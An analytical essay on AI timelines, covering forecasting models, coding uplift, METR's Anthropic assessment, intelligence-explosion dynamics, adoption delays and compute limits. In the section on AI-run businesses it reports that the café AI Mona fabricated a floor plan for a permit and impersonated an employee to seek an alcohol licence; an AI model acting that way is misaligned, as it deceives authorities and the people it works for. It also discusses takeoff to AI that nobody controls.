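The AI Futures Project uses a model to estimate dates from such trends. The model forecasts effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in methods, and estimates how much of it an automated coder needs. Until the summer, the group based the second estimate on METR's time horizons. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added coding uplift and revenue as two other bases for it.

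Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. All three gave at least a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027. They differed far more on the date by which they were 90% sure it would arrive, which was April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland.

The weakness of forecasting from time horizons is that it is unclear how long a horizon an automated coder needs. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead explain that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one in April 2026 because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Suppose the 80% horizon is now four hours and doubles every four months. A horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, is then nine doublings, or three years,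 away. Reaching a working month would take under two years, and reaching three working years would take three and a half. Lifland and colleagues concede that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

They also report strong disagreement about whether the doubling time will shrink. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon in this example reaches one year after about two years instead of three, and becomes infinite after 40 months. An infinite horizon is conceivable, since it would mean that an AI could notice and fix its own mistakes well enough to keep going on a task of any length.

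Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, has a clearer endpoint. Engineers without AI have an uplift of 1x, so the gain from AI is the uplift minus one. The simple version of the model assumes that this gain grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and an uplift of 20x at the automated-coder milestone. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

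| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Doublings to reach 20x | Wait | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2x | 10 months | 4.2 | 42 months | February 2030 |
| 1.2x | 10 months | 6.6 | 66 months | February 2032 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 months | May 2027 |

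The uplift assumed at the milestone makes little difference. The full model gives 32x, and using that figure adds less than four months to the wait. The starting uplift matters more, and the doubling time matters most because the whole wait is proportional to it.

But a steady exponential could fail near the end because of work that AI cannot do. If AI did 90% of an engineer's work instantly and the other 10% took as long as before, the uplift would be only 10x. Reaching 20x requires AI to remove 95% of the time the work used to take. Tasks that models never complete, such as the third that GPT-5 always failed, could therefore keep the uplift below 20x for years. The full model assumes that AI will eventually do every coding task, since Lifland and colleagues think it unrealistic that people will stay better at some of them forever. They are probably right, but the assumption doesn't tell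 us how long the last few percent will take.

For the revenue anchor, the group relates the leading AI company's revenue to its ECI score and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it reached the milestone. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the score. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers. The group expects revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. If the milestone required a twentyfold increase in revenue, a company would reach it in 20 months if its revenue grew sixfold a year, and in 33 months if it grew threefold a year.

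Kokotajlo found it striking that all three anchors gave nearly the same date. This is some evidence that no single anchor is badly wrong, but the anchors are not independent. One person chose the inputs for all three, which feed into the same model. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing inputs. Lifland, who did see the simple uplift results before choosing his own inputs, moved his final forecast later to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

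### How much AI speeds up the people who use it

Kokotajlo's 2x was a compromise between very different estimates. At the low end, a METR study published in February 2026 found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. At the high end, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4x in an internal survey in April.

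Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, privately estimated the figure at 1.7x. His estimate covered all the labour in AI research, so it would presumably have been higher for coding alone. But it was still far below the survey result, and he thought uplift had been growing more slowly than the staff reports implied.

The figures in those reports had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain over 1x grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, which gives a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about three and a half months because the newest model in the period, Mythos Preview, was above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of deference to Greenblatt and Lifland.

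People who work at an AI company may well overestimate how much its product helps them, but that would distort the level of uplift more than its growth rate. If staff always reported three times the true gain, the real uplift in April would have been 2x rather than 4x, but the doubling time would be the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the exaggeration had increased, for example because enthusiasm spread through the company during those months.

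METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that didn't rely on self-reports. METR gave people eight hours to make a training program run faster and randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, released about four months after Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

This pilot compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. If the older model already doubled people's speed on this task, the newer one would make them 3.6 times as fast as they are without AI. The gain, meaning the speed multiplier minus one, would have risen from 1 to 2.6 in four months, a doubling time of about three months. That is faster than Kokotajlo assumed. But this is one pilot on one task, and a program's running time is unusually easy to measure,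 so the result probably overstates how much AI helps with most research.

### Tasks that AI can check for itself

How much AI speeds up research depends on which kinds of work it does well. Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026) that AI's skill was extremely uneven. He thought public models already had a 50% time horizon of somewhere between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. That was about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, while he had expected it to be four times.

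Greenblatt attributes the gap to the AI's method of writing a set of tests and then changing its program until they pass. Poor decisions rarely ruin the project because a later test exposes them, so the AI makes progress as long as it keeps going. The tests also make such tasks easier for companies to train on. Once an AI can recover from most of its errors, each doubling of the horizon becomes easier than the last, and he thinks this is already happening for these tasks.

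He tested the idea on two software projects that he estimated would take people 3 to 30 years of work. The AIs completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality. On a difficult AI research task, they completed only a few days to a little over a week of work. They were bad at finding good ideas and choosing among them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

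The two results together support only a moderate change in the forecast. Most AI research is unlike the software projects, because experiments on large models are expensive and someone has to decide which ones to run and what the results mean. Greenblatt thought the "taste" and "judgment" needed for these decisions were improving more slowly than other skills. He still raised his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit under 30%. He defines full automation as the point at which losing all the human researchers would slow the work by only about 5%.

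Clark puts the probability at more than 60% for the same date. He draws on several benchmarks where scores had risen quickly. On SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. On a test of reproducing published research, it rose from 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a small training program. Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

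His main argument is that AI research advances mostly by making a working system bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, and only occasionally through an insight like the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If so, AI could automate research without being very creative. Some of his evidence was less favourable. When AI agents tried to train small models for particular tests, the best scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for models that human experts had trained.

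Clark and Greenblatt disagree less than their percentages suggest, because they are forecasting different milestones. Clark's is an AI that could plausibly build its own successor, and he accepts that it might improve itself more slowly without new insights. Greenblatt's is harder to reach because it requires research to continue at almost full speed. They do disagree about how much judgment matters. Clark's figure is reasonable if most progress comes from methodical engineering. But if progress depends on choosing well among experiments that cost millions of dollars, success on cheap tests is much weaker evidence that AI can automate research.

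### What happens on real research work

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own research, which show how far benchmark performance carries over to actual research work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

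This is well below what METR's horizons would suggest. On the simple curve described earlier, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete about 84% of three-hour tasks. A 46% success rate on such tasks implies a horizon of about two and a half hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the figures at 80% success and finds a much bigger gap, with extrapolated METR horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

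METR had warned about this. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and require no knowledge of an organisation's history. METR likens its human completion times to those of a new hire or freelancer, and says AI does worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result.

This kind of gap delays automation but doesn't necessarily prevent it. If the real horizon stays at one thirty-third of the measured one, it is five doublings behind, or about 20 months if each doubling takes four months. If the gap keeps widening, the delay has no fixed limit. Naam thinks it is widening, because at 80% success OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations. The results for two-to-four-hour tasks suggest faster growth. Success rose from 23% to 46%, which nearly triples the odds and, on the same simple curve, implies a doubling time of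 four to five months. OpenAI's researchers may also have given their agents harder tasks as the agents improved, in which case the true growth was faster.

OpenAI's target fits the early forecasts. In September 2026, the company said in a post titled *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A target is a weaker guide than a forecast, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met its targets. However, it had set the September 2026 date for the intern well in advance.

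Other tests of real work show the same weakness Greenblatt described. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. For its November results, METR had models design new AI evaluations, which is a normal part of its research. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

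### The evidence from inside Anthropic

All these tests measure parts of research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates AI's total effect on progress. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

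Estimates of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up are very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR would not be surprised by a true value near 1.3 or 3. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

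If the central estimate is right, AI speeds up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve perhaps two and a half to three times as fast to double overall progress. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, making methods improve three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that AI multiplies researchers' labour by about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of about 12.

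The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI has made progress 1.24 times as fast. The same reasoning, without the allowance for harder ideas, gives a labour uplift of about 2x, which is what Kokotajlo assumed for coding in August. If we roughly assume that coding uplift equals labour uplift and repeat the uplift calculation from November, a current uplift of 2x still puts the automated coder 21 months away, in August 2028, while an uplift of 10x leaves only about one doubling, or five months.

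Even so, the assessment weakens several objections to early dates. Until this autumn, a sceptic could point to METR's figures of 1.04x to 1.2x and say AI barely helped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. METR is also confident that growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Some economists had argued that extra labour would achieve little because researchers would be waiting for computers to run their experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a doubling of speed rules out the strong version of that view, though a shortage of computing power could still slow research later.

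It also showed that the August model was too slow. The group infers from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Even on Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the model gave that less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. Their simple extrapolations mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these use METR's estimate or reports from Anthropic's staff, so their agreement is again weaker evidence than the number of methods suggests.

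The objection about clean tasks has weakened less, because Anthropic's index also consists of well-specified problems. The objection about judgment has also weakened less. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Halstead mentions contrary evidence in preliminary, unpublished results from P-Zero Research, where Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing promising research directions on problems with checkable answers.

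AI can also speed up research a great deal before its judgment is good. Greenblatt noted in April that much progress comes from fairly uninteresting work, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste would help a lot as long as people supplied the ideas. That could explain why work sped up twofold at Anthropic while AI had not designed a single useful evaluation at METR. Judgment is harder to automate. Greenblatt thought in April that AI was at least several years from matching the best researchers at deciding how to use expensive computing power. AI can take over research completely by 2028 only if that estimate is too long or companies find a way to make progress without such judgment.

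## Estimating the delay between automated AI research and a changed world

Automated AI research would at first change little outside the companies that had it. A prediction that AI will transform the world within two years therefore also depends on how long automated researchers would take to build much more capable AI, and how long that AI would take to change hospitals, factories and offices. Forecasters have modelled the first delay in some detail, but their evidence on the second is mostly historical comparisons and a few small experiments.

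### How AI research could feed on itself

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop with two steps. Better AI does more research, faster, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. That larger workforce then builds still better AI. If progress keeps accelerating, years of advances could happen in months, which people in the field call an intelligence explosion.

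Most of the debate concerns software, because a company can start using a better model almost immediately, while better chips take years to manufacture and install. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that one such company's computers could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if AI were that good at research and cost no more to run than it does now.

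Adding researchers doesn't guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) repeats a researcher's remark that some work that took a year of a doctorate a decade ago now takes an afternoon, thanks partly to shared code. That is loosely a 365-fold gain in productivity, yet it only kept progress roughly constant.

The returns to research effort, *r*, describe the balance. This is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce, and each efficiency doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. In this example, the first doubling takes four months.

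| Returns to research (*r*) | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for five doublings, a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 29 months |
| 1 | the same | 20 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 13 months |

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about 18 months.

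Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is less confident. Standard models assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does per chip. Progress accelerates only if the returns on both are above one. The estimated return is 3.45 for the share of tasks, but only 1.07 for work per chip, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

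Progress took off in 49% of simulations. It took off in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of how quickly efficiency is improving differ by a factor of about ten, so better measurement could raise or lower the 49% substantially. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models, and a shortage for either purpose would make takeoff less likely than 49%.

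### Experiments, judgment and retraining

Nobody knows how much such a shortage would matter. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents two models that give opposite results. In the baseline model, extra thinking can largely make up for a lack of computing power. The alternative model assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems, which makes thinking and computing power nearly useless without each other. The answer depends on whether small experiments show what will work at full size. Chan and colleagues say that they sometimes do, but that the data don't yet show how often.

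When experiments are scarce, a company's choice of which to run matters more. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) therefore puts research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, at the centre of takeoff. The model starts with the automated coder. AI then improves its research taste until it matches the best human researcher and can run the whole research programme. Finally, it improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, passing top-expert-dominating AI on the way. The group defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

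Faster coding helps less and less along this path, because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. A very fast takeoff usually requires AI's research taste to improve faster than ideas become harder to find. With the median settings of December 2025, it didn't improve that fast. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last, though in 38% of simulations the doublings got shorter. After adjusting for things the model left out, such as AI's help in designing and making chips, Lifland gave a 30% chance of less than a year between the automated coder and superintelligence, and a 60% chance of less than three years.

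Those odds come from before August 2026, when the model was corrected. Until then, it assumed that a better method sped up research as soon as the AI found it, but a company has to train a model with the new method before it benefits. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. At that rate, six generations of AI trained from scratch, one after another, would take at least 18 months, however quickly the AI designed them. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now simulate the leading company's training run, which made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. A company could avoid part of the wait by improving an existing model instead of starting again, or by making training faster, but it is unclear how far it could take either approach.

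Halstead adjusts the results at both ends. The model doesn't account for the possibility that AI may speed up chip design and production, which matters most when takeoff is slow enough for new factories to be built. He therefore randomly caps each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, with equal chances. A simulated takeoff of 12 years, counted from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI, stays at 12 a quarter of the time and is otherwise shortened to ten, five or two.

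At the short end, he gives a 25% chance that some unknown step makes takeoff last at least six months. The numbers are guesses. But the group overlooked retraining until this year, so it seems right to allow for another missed step, and 25% looks low, if anything.

### Why Ord doubts there will be an explosion

Ord thinks the loop probably won't cause an explosion, although he finds one credible enough to call it among the biggest issues in AI. Part of his case is mathematical. In the example above with *r* at 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 19 months. No one expects that to happen. One reason, Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is the time it takes to go once around the loop, which he calls the generation time.

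AI improves in rounds. If every round takes at least some minimum time, AI can't improve without limit by any fixed date, however much each round adds. A round can take seconds for changes to the software around a model, months for training a new model, or decades for developing a new kind of chip-making machine. The gains from short rounds run out quickly unless the model itself also improves. Ord considers it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and later level off.

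This rules out only the most extreme outcomes. Ord himself says that a simple tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, which would be dangerous even without an explosion.

His other objections are about research. In an interview recorded in July 2026 and summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80000_Hours, 2026), he argued that AI research also involves spotting the important problems and inventing new designs, which AI hadn't shown it could do. In the transcript, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says that even instantaneous programming might not change the timelines much. He also argues that even if AI could do everything human researchers do, progress might still flatten out as the systems became more complex or approached some limit.

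Ord also mentions a rule of thumb from Tom Davidson, who models these feedback loops at Forethought, that they would produce about five years of progress in one year, followed by a plateau. The effect on the world would depend on how advanced AI was at the start. If that year had begun before ChatGPT, it would have been very disruptive but would have ended with roughly the AI of mid-2026, which Ord considers somewhat manageable. Compressing the next five years of progress into one could end with AI that nobody controls.

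METR's findings at Anthropic, published after the interview, suggest that automating the routine parts of research mattered more than Ord expected, but they don't refute his argument about breakthroughs. Given this and Tadepalli's simulations, the chance of an explosion is roughly even or a little lower, and automating research is more likely to produce a large but temporary speed-up.

### A brilliant graduate on the first day of work

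Even a superintelligence might not be ready for most senior jobs. Ord compares it to an extraordinarily bright new graduate. It could be the most capable applicant for any position in journalism, politics or business, and employers would still start it at the bottom. Running Apple, for example, takes knowledge of how the company works, trusting relationships, and experience of things going wrong. Ord estimates that gaining these could add six months to 20 years to the delay, depending on the job.

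AI can gain experience faster than a graduate because its copies can pool what they learn. If a thousand copies work in a thousand companies for a year, each gains the equivalent of a thousand years in the office. But all that experience comes from the same year, so if there was no recession that year, none of the copies has managed a company through one. Ord's delay should therefore be short for work in which the same situations recur every week, such as accounting or customer service, and long for work in which the most instructive events happen once a decade.

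Outside office work, AI would also face delays like those already described for new drugs. Chan and colleagues add the time needed to build new supply chains.

### The argument that adoption takes decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, extended this reasoning to the whole economy in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. AI companies can invent methods quickly, but adoption depends on how fast workers, firms and laws change. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this has always taken decades for technologies that affect every part of the economy.

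Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after the first power stations opened, factories gained little from it, because owners put electric motors into buildings designed for steam. The gains came when they rebuilt the factories around the production line. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowest where mistakes can kill, as in medicine, since hospitals and regulators will demand proof of safety first. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes the result as a world in which AI matters about as much as the internet or smartphones, and societies have time to adapt.

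Electricity is an imperfect comparison, though. A factory owner had to tear out shafts and belts, but a company that wants an AI worker already has the computers. An AI that could do any remote job could also do much of the reorganising. New companies can build themselves around AI from the start, without waiting for old ones to change.

Falling computing costs will also shorten the delay. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, so today's most expensive AI tasks would become cheap even if AI never got any smarter. Lower costs wouldn't help much where cost isn't the obstacle, as in clinical trials.

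The decades-long estimate also covers only the uses of AI that people choose to adopt. Chan and colleagues give the example of a virus and a vaccine, both designed with AI. The virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture and inject the vaccine. Slow adoption could therefore make a disaster worse.

### Freelance projects, a café and a shop

The best measure of how much paid work AI can do from start to finish is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They gave AI agents real freelance projects and had people judge whether a client would find the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were at about 21%.

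The odds of success grew 27-fold in 13 months, which made any 2025 claim that AI was useless for whole projects out of date. But the savings for freelance clients are limited because they don't know in advance which 41% of projects will turn out well. Suppose a professional charges $600 for a project, while an AI attempt costs $20 and checking the result costs $100. A client who tries the AI first and hires the professional when it fails pays an average of about $472 ($120 plus 58.7% of $600), which saves 21%. At the 2025 success rate, trying the AI first would have cost more than going straight to the professional. At a success rate of 90%, it would save 70%.

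Adoption may therefore look slow for years and then speed up sharply as reliability improves, so low usage today doesn't necessarily mean decades of delay.

Most jobs, however, don't come with a brief as freelance projects do. Wiblin's July 2026 survey of the evidence includes results for both kinds of work. On OpenAI's GDPval, a set of well-specified tasks from 44 professions, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, although the graders were also AI. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of work with thousands of messy files, the same model did everything required in only about 3% of tasks.

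The company Andon Labs put AI in charge of real businesses. In Stockholm, an AI called Mona runs a café. It arranged electricity and broadband, and it manages two baristas over Slack. It also made up a floor plan for a permit application, impersonated an Andon employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and ordered 120 eggs even though the café had no way to cook them. After two months, the café had sold about $10,000 of coffee and pastries, and its bank balance had dropped from $18,000 to $2,000. The balance of a San Francisco shop run by another AI, Luna, fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. According to Wiblin, Luna did almost no long-term strategic planning.

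Neither business has a similar human-run shop to compare it with, and most new cafés fail anyway. The simulation Vending-Bench 2 allows a rough comparison with humans. Models start with $500 and a vending machine, and by July they were finishing with around $10,000, up from $1,000 a year before. Its creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. All of these results come from models older than Fable 5.2, and given how fast the Remote Labor Index moved, they may already understate what AI can do. Still, this kind of evidence is worth watching, because a profitable AI-run shop would be better evidence of how close a changed world is than another ten points on a coding test.

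### What adoption looks like so far

AI companies have adopted AI very quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Few other employers know the technology as well or have as much reason to use it, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on how quickly hospitals or the civil service will adopt AI than to a forecast.

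AI companies' revenue is a rough guide to how much the rest of the economy uses AI. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May. Wiblin calculated that if it kept growing at the same rate, it would exceed the size of the world economy in early 2028. Such trends don't last, and in December *Fortune* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months. That is about 0.05% of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. Revenue understates how much customers benefit, but most of the economy's work is clearly still done without AI.

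A shortage of chips may also slow adoption. The rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, although it would normally have fallen. Wiblin thinks it rose because demand for AI is growing even faster than the world's supply of computing power, which triples every year, while the number of machines that print the chips grows by only about 20% a year. A company that automated its research would also want chips for that work, which would leave fewer to rent to customers.

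### Adding the delays to a date

To see how all this affects a forecast, suppose the first step, the automated coder, arrives in mid-2028. That was Kokotajlo's median when he and his colleagues updated their forecasts in early 2026.

| Case | From automated coder to superintelligence | From superintelligence to a changed world | The world has changed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 year | 1 year | mid-2030 |
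| Middling | 3 years | 6 years | mid-2037 |
| Long | 10 years | 20 years | mid-2058 |

People who agree on when the automated coder will arrive can therefore still differ by 28 years on when AI will transform the world, and more evidence about coding wouldn't narrow that gap.

Adding the delays probably overstates the total, because companies would keep adopting weaker AI during takeoff. If half of the six years in the middling case overlapped with takeoff, the date would be mid-2034.

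The short case requires both a fast takeoff and rapid change in the world afterward. Someone who accepts Lifland's 30% chance of a takeoff in under a year, and gives a 20% chance that the world changes within a year after that, gets 6% if the two are independent. They probably aren't, since a superintelligence that arrived that fast might also be unusually good at getting itself adopted, so 10% might be more reasonable. Early starts and fast takeoffs are also correlated in the AI Futures Project's simulations, but Kokotajlo has doubts about that link and suspects that a late start could bring an even faster takeoff, because so many chips would have accumulated by then.

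If an automated coder arrived in mid-2027, the short case would move up only to mid-2029, because it allows two years for both delays together. For the world to have changed by December 2028, two years from now, either the automated coder has to arrive almost immediately or the two delays together have to take less than two years.

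## Judging whether the chance falls after about 2030

The cases above all start with an automated coder in mid-2028. If none has arrived by about 2030, each later year may be less likely to bring one. AI has improved quickly because companies keep multiplying the computing power, money and people they put into it, and they can't do that at the present rate for much longer.

Benjamin Todd makes this case in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026). He argues that developers are most likely to reach a new capability while they are adding computing power and researchers fastest. He expects computing power for AI to keep tripling each year until at least 2028. After that, either AI earns enough money and does enough of the research to keep progress going, or progress slows. He thinks we will find out which between about 2028 and 2032. A slowdown could lower the hazard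 even if a forecaster learned nothing from waiting, unlike in the earlier example of a fast and a slow world.

### Gains that companies can make only once

Part of the recent growth came from changes that nobody can repeat. AI chips take up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them, so their share can double only once more. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever worked, used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it. Epoch AI found that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and developers will probably reach that limit around 2027.

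Once these gains run out, growth in computing power depends on new chip factories. Todd thinks ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, might supply only enough machines to raise world chip production by 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, computing power would grow by just over 50% a year, and the ninefold increase that now takes two years would take about five.

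Growth in research staff has a similar limit. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and 3,000 in March 2025. At that growth rate, it would have more than 50,000 by 2030 and about 170,000 by 2032. Todd expects the research workforce to grow more slowly in the early 2030s, unless AI can replace researchers by then.

### What the present trends would require

The other trends become just as implausible when extended. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, estimated in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending at the five largest cloud companies is growing 70% a year, and Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives a total of $777 billion for 2026. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future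 with AI, puts AI data centre capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, growing 2.2-fold a year.

| | 2026 | Growth per year | 2030 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations to train the largest model | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.55x | 2 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | $777 billion | 1.7x | $6.5 trillion | $19 trillion |
| Capacity of AI data centres | 30 GW | 2.2x | 700 GW | 3,400 GW |
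| Revenue of the leading AI companies | $100 billion | 3x | $8 trillion | $73 trillion |

The 2030 column describes a conceivable investment boom, on the scale of the railways. The 2032 column would require capital spending equal to about a fifth of today's world output, and nearly all the electricity the world now generates. These trends will slow before 2032 unless AI has transformed the economy by then, but it is uncertain when they will slow and by how much.

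Investors expect AI spending to level off soon. Vanguard's consensus forecast shows it rising to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then staying at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion until 2030. But FactSet's *Hyperscalers Tap External Financing as AI Capex Outruns Cash Flow* (2026) reports that analysts have repeatedly raised such estimates and pushed back the year of fastest growth.

Forecasts of capacity disagree far more. Europe 2031 expects about 370 gigawatts by 2031, with growth slowing to 1.25-fold a year. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects much less. It expects data centres of all kinds to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). The AI share of the increase is about 375 terawatt-hours, or 43 gigawatts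 running continuously. Europe 2031 expects 340 gigawatts of new capacity, about eight times as much, and idle time and the extra year can't explain the difference.

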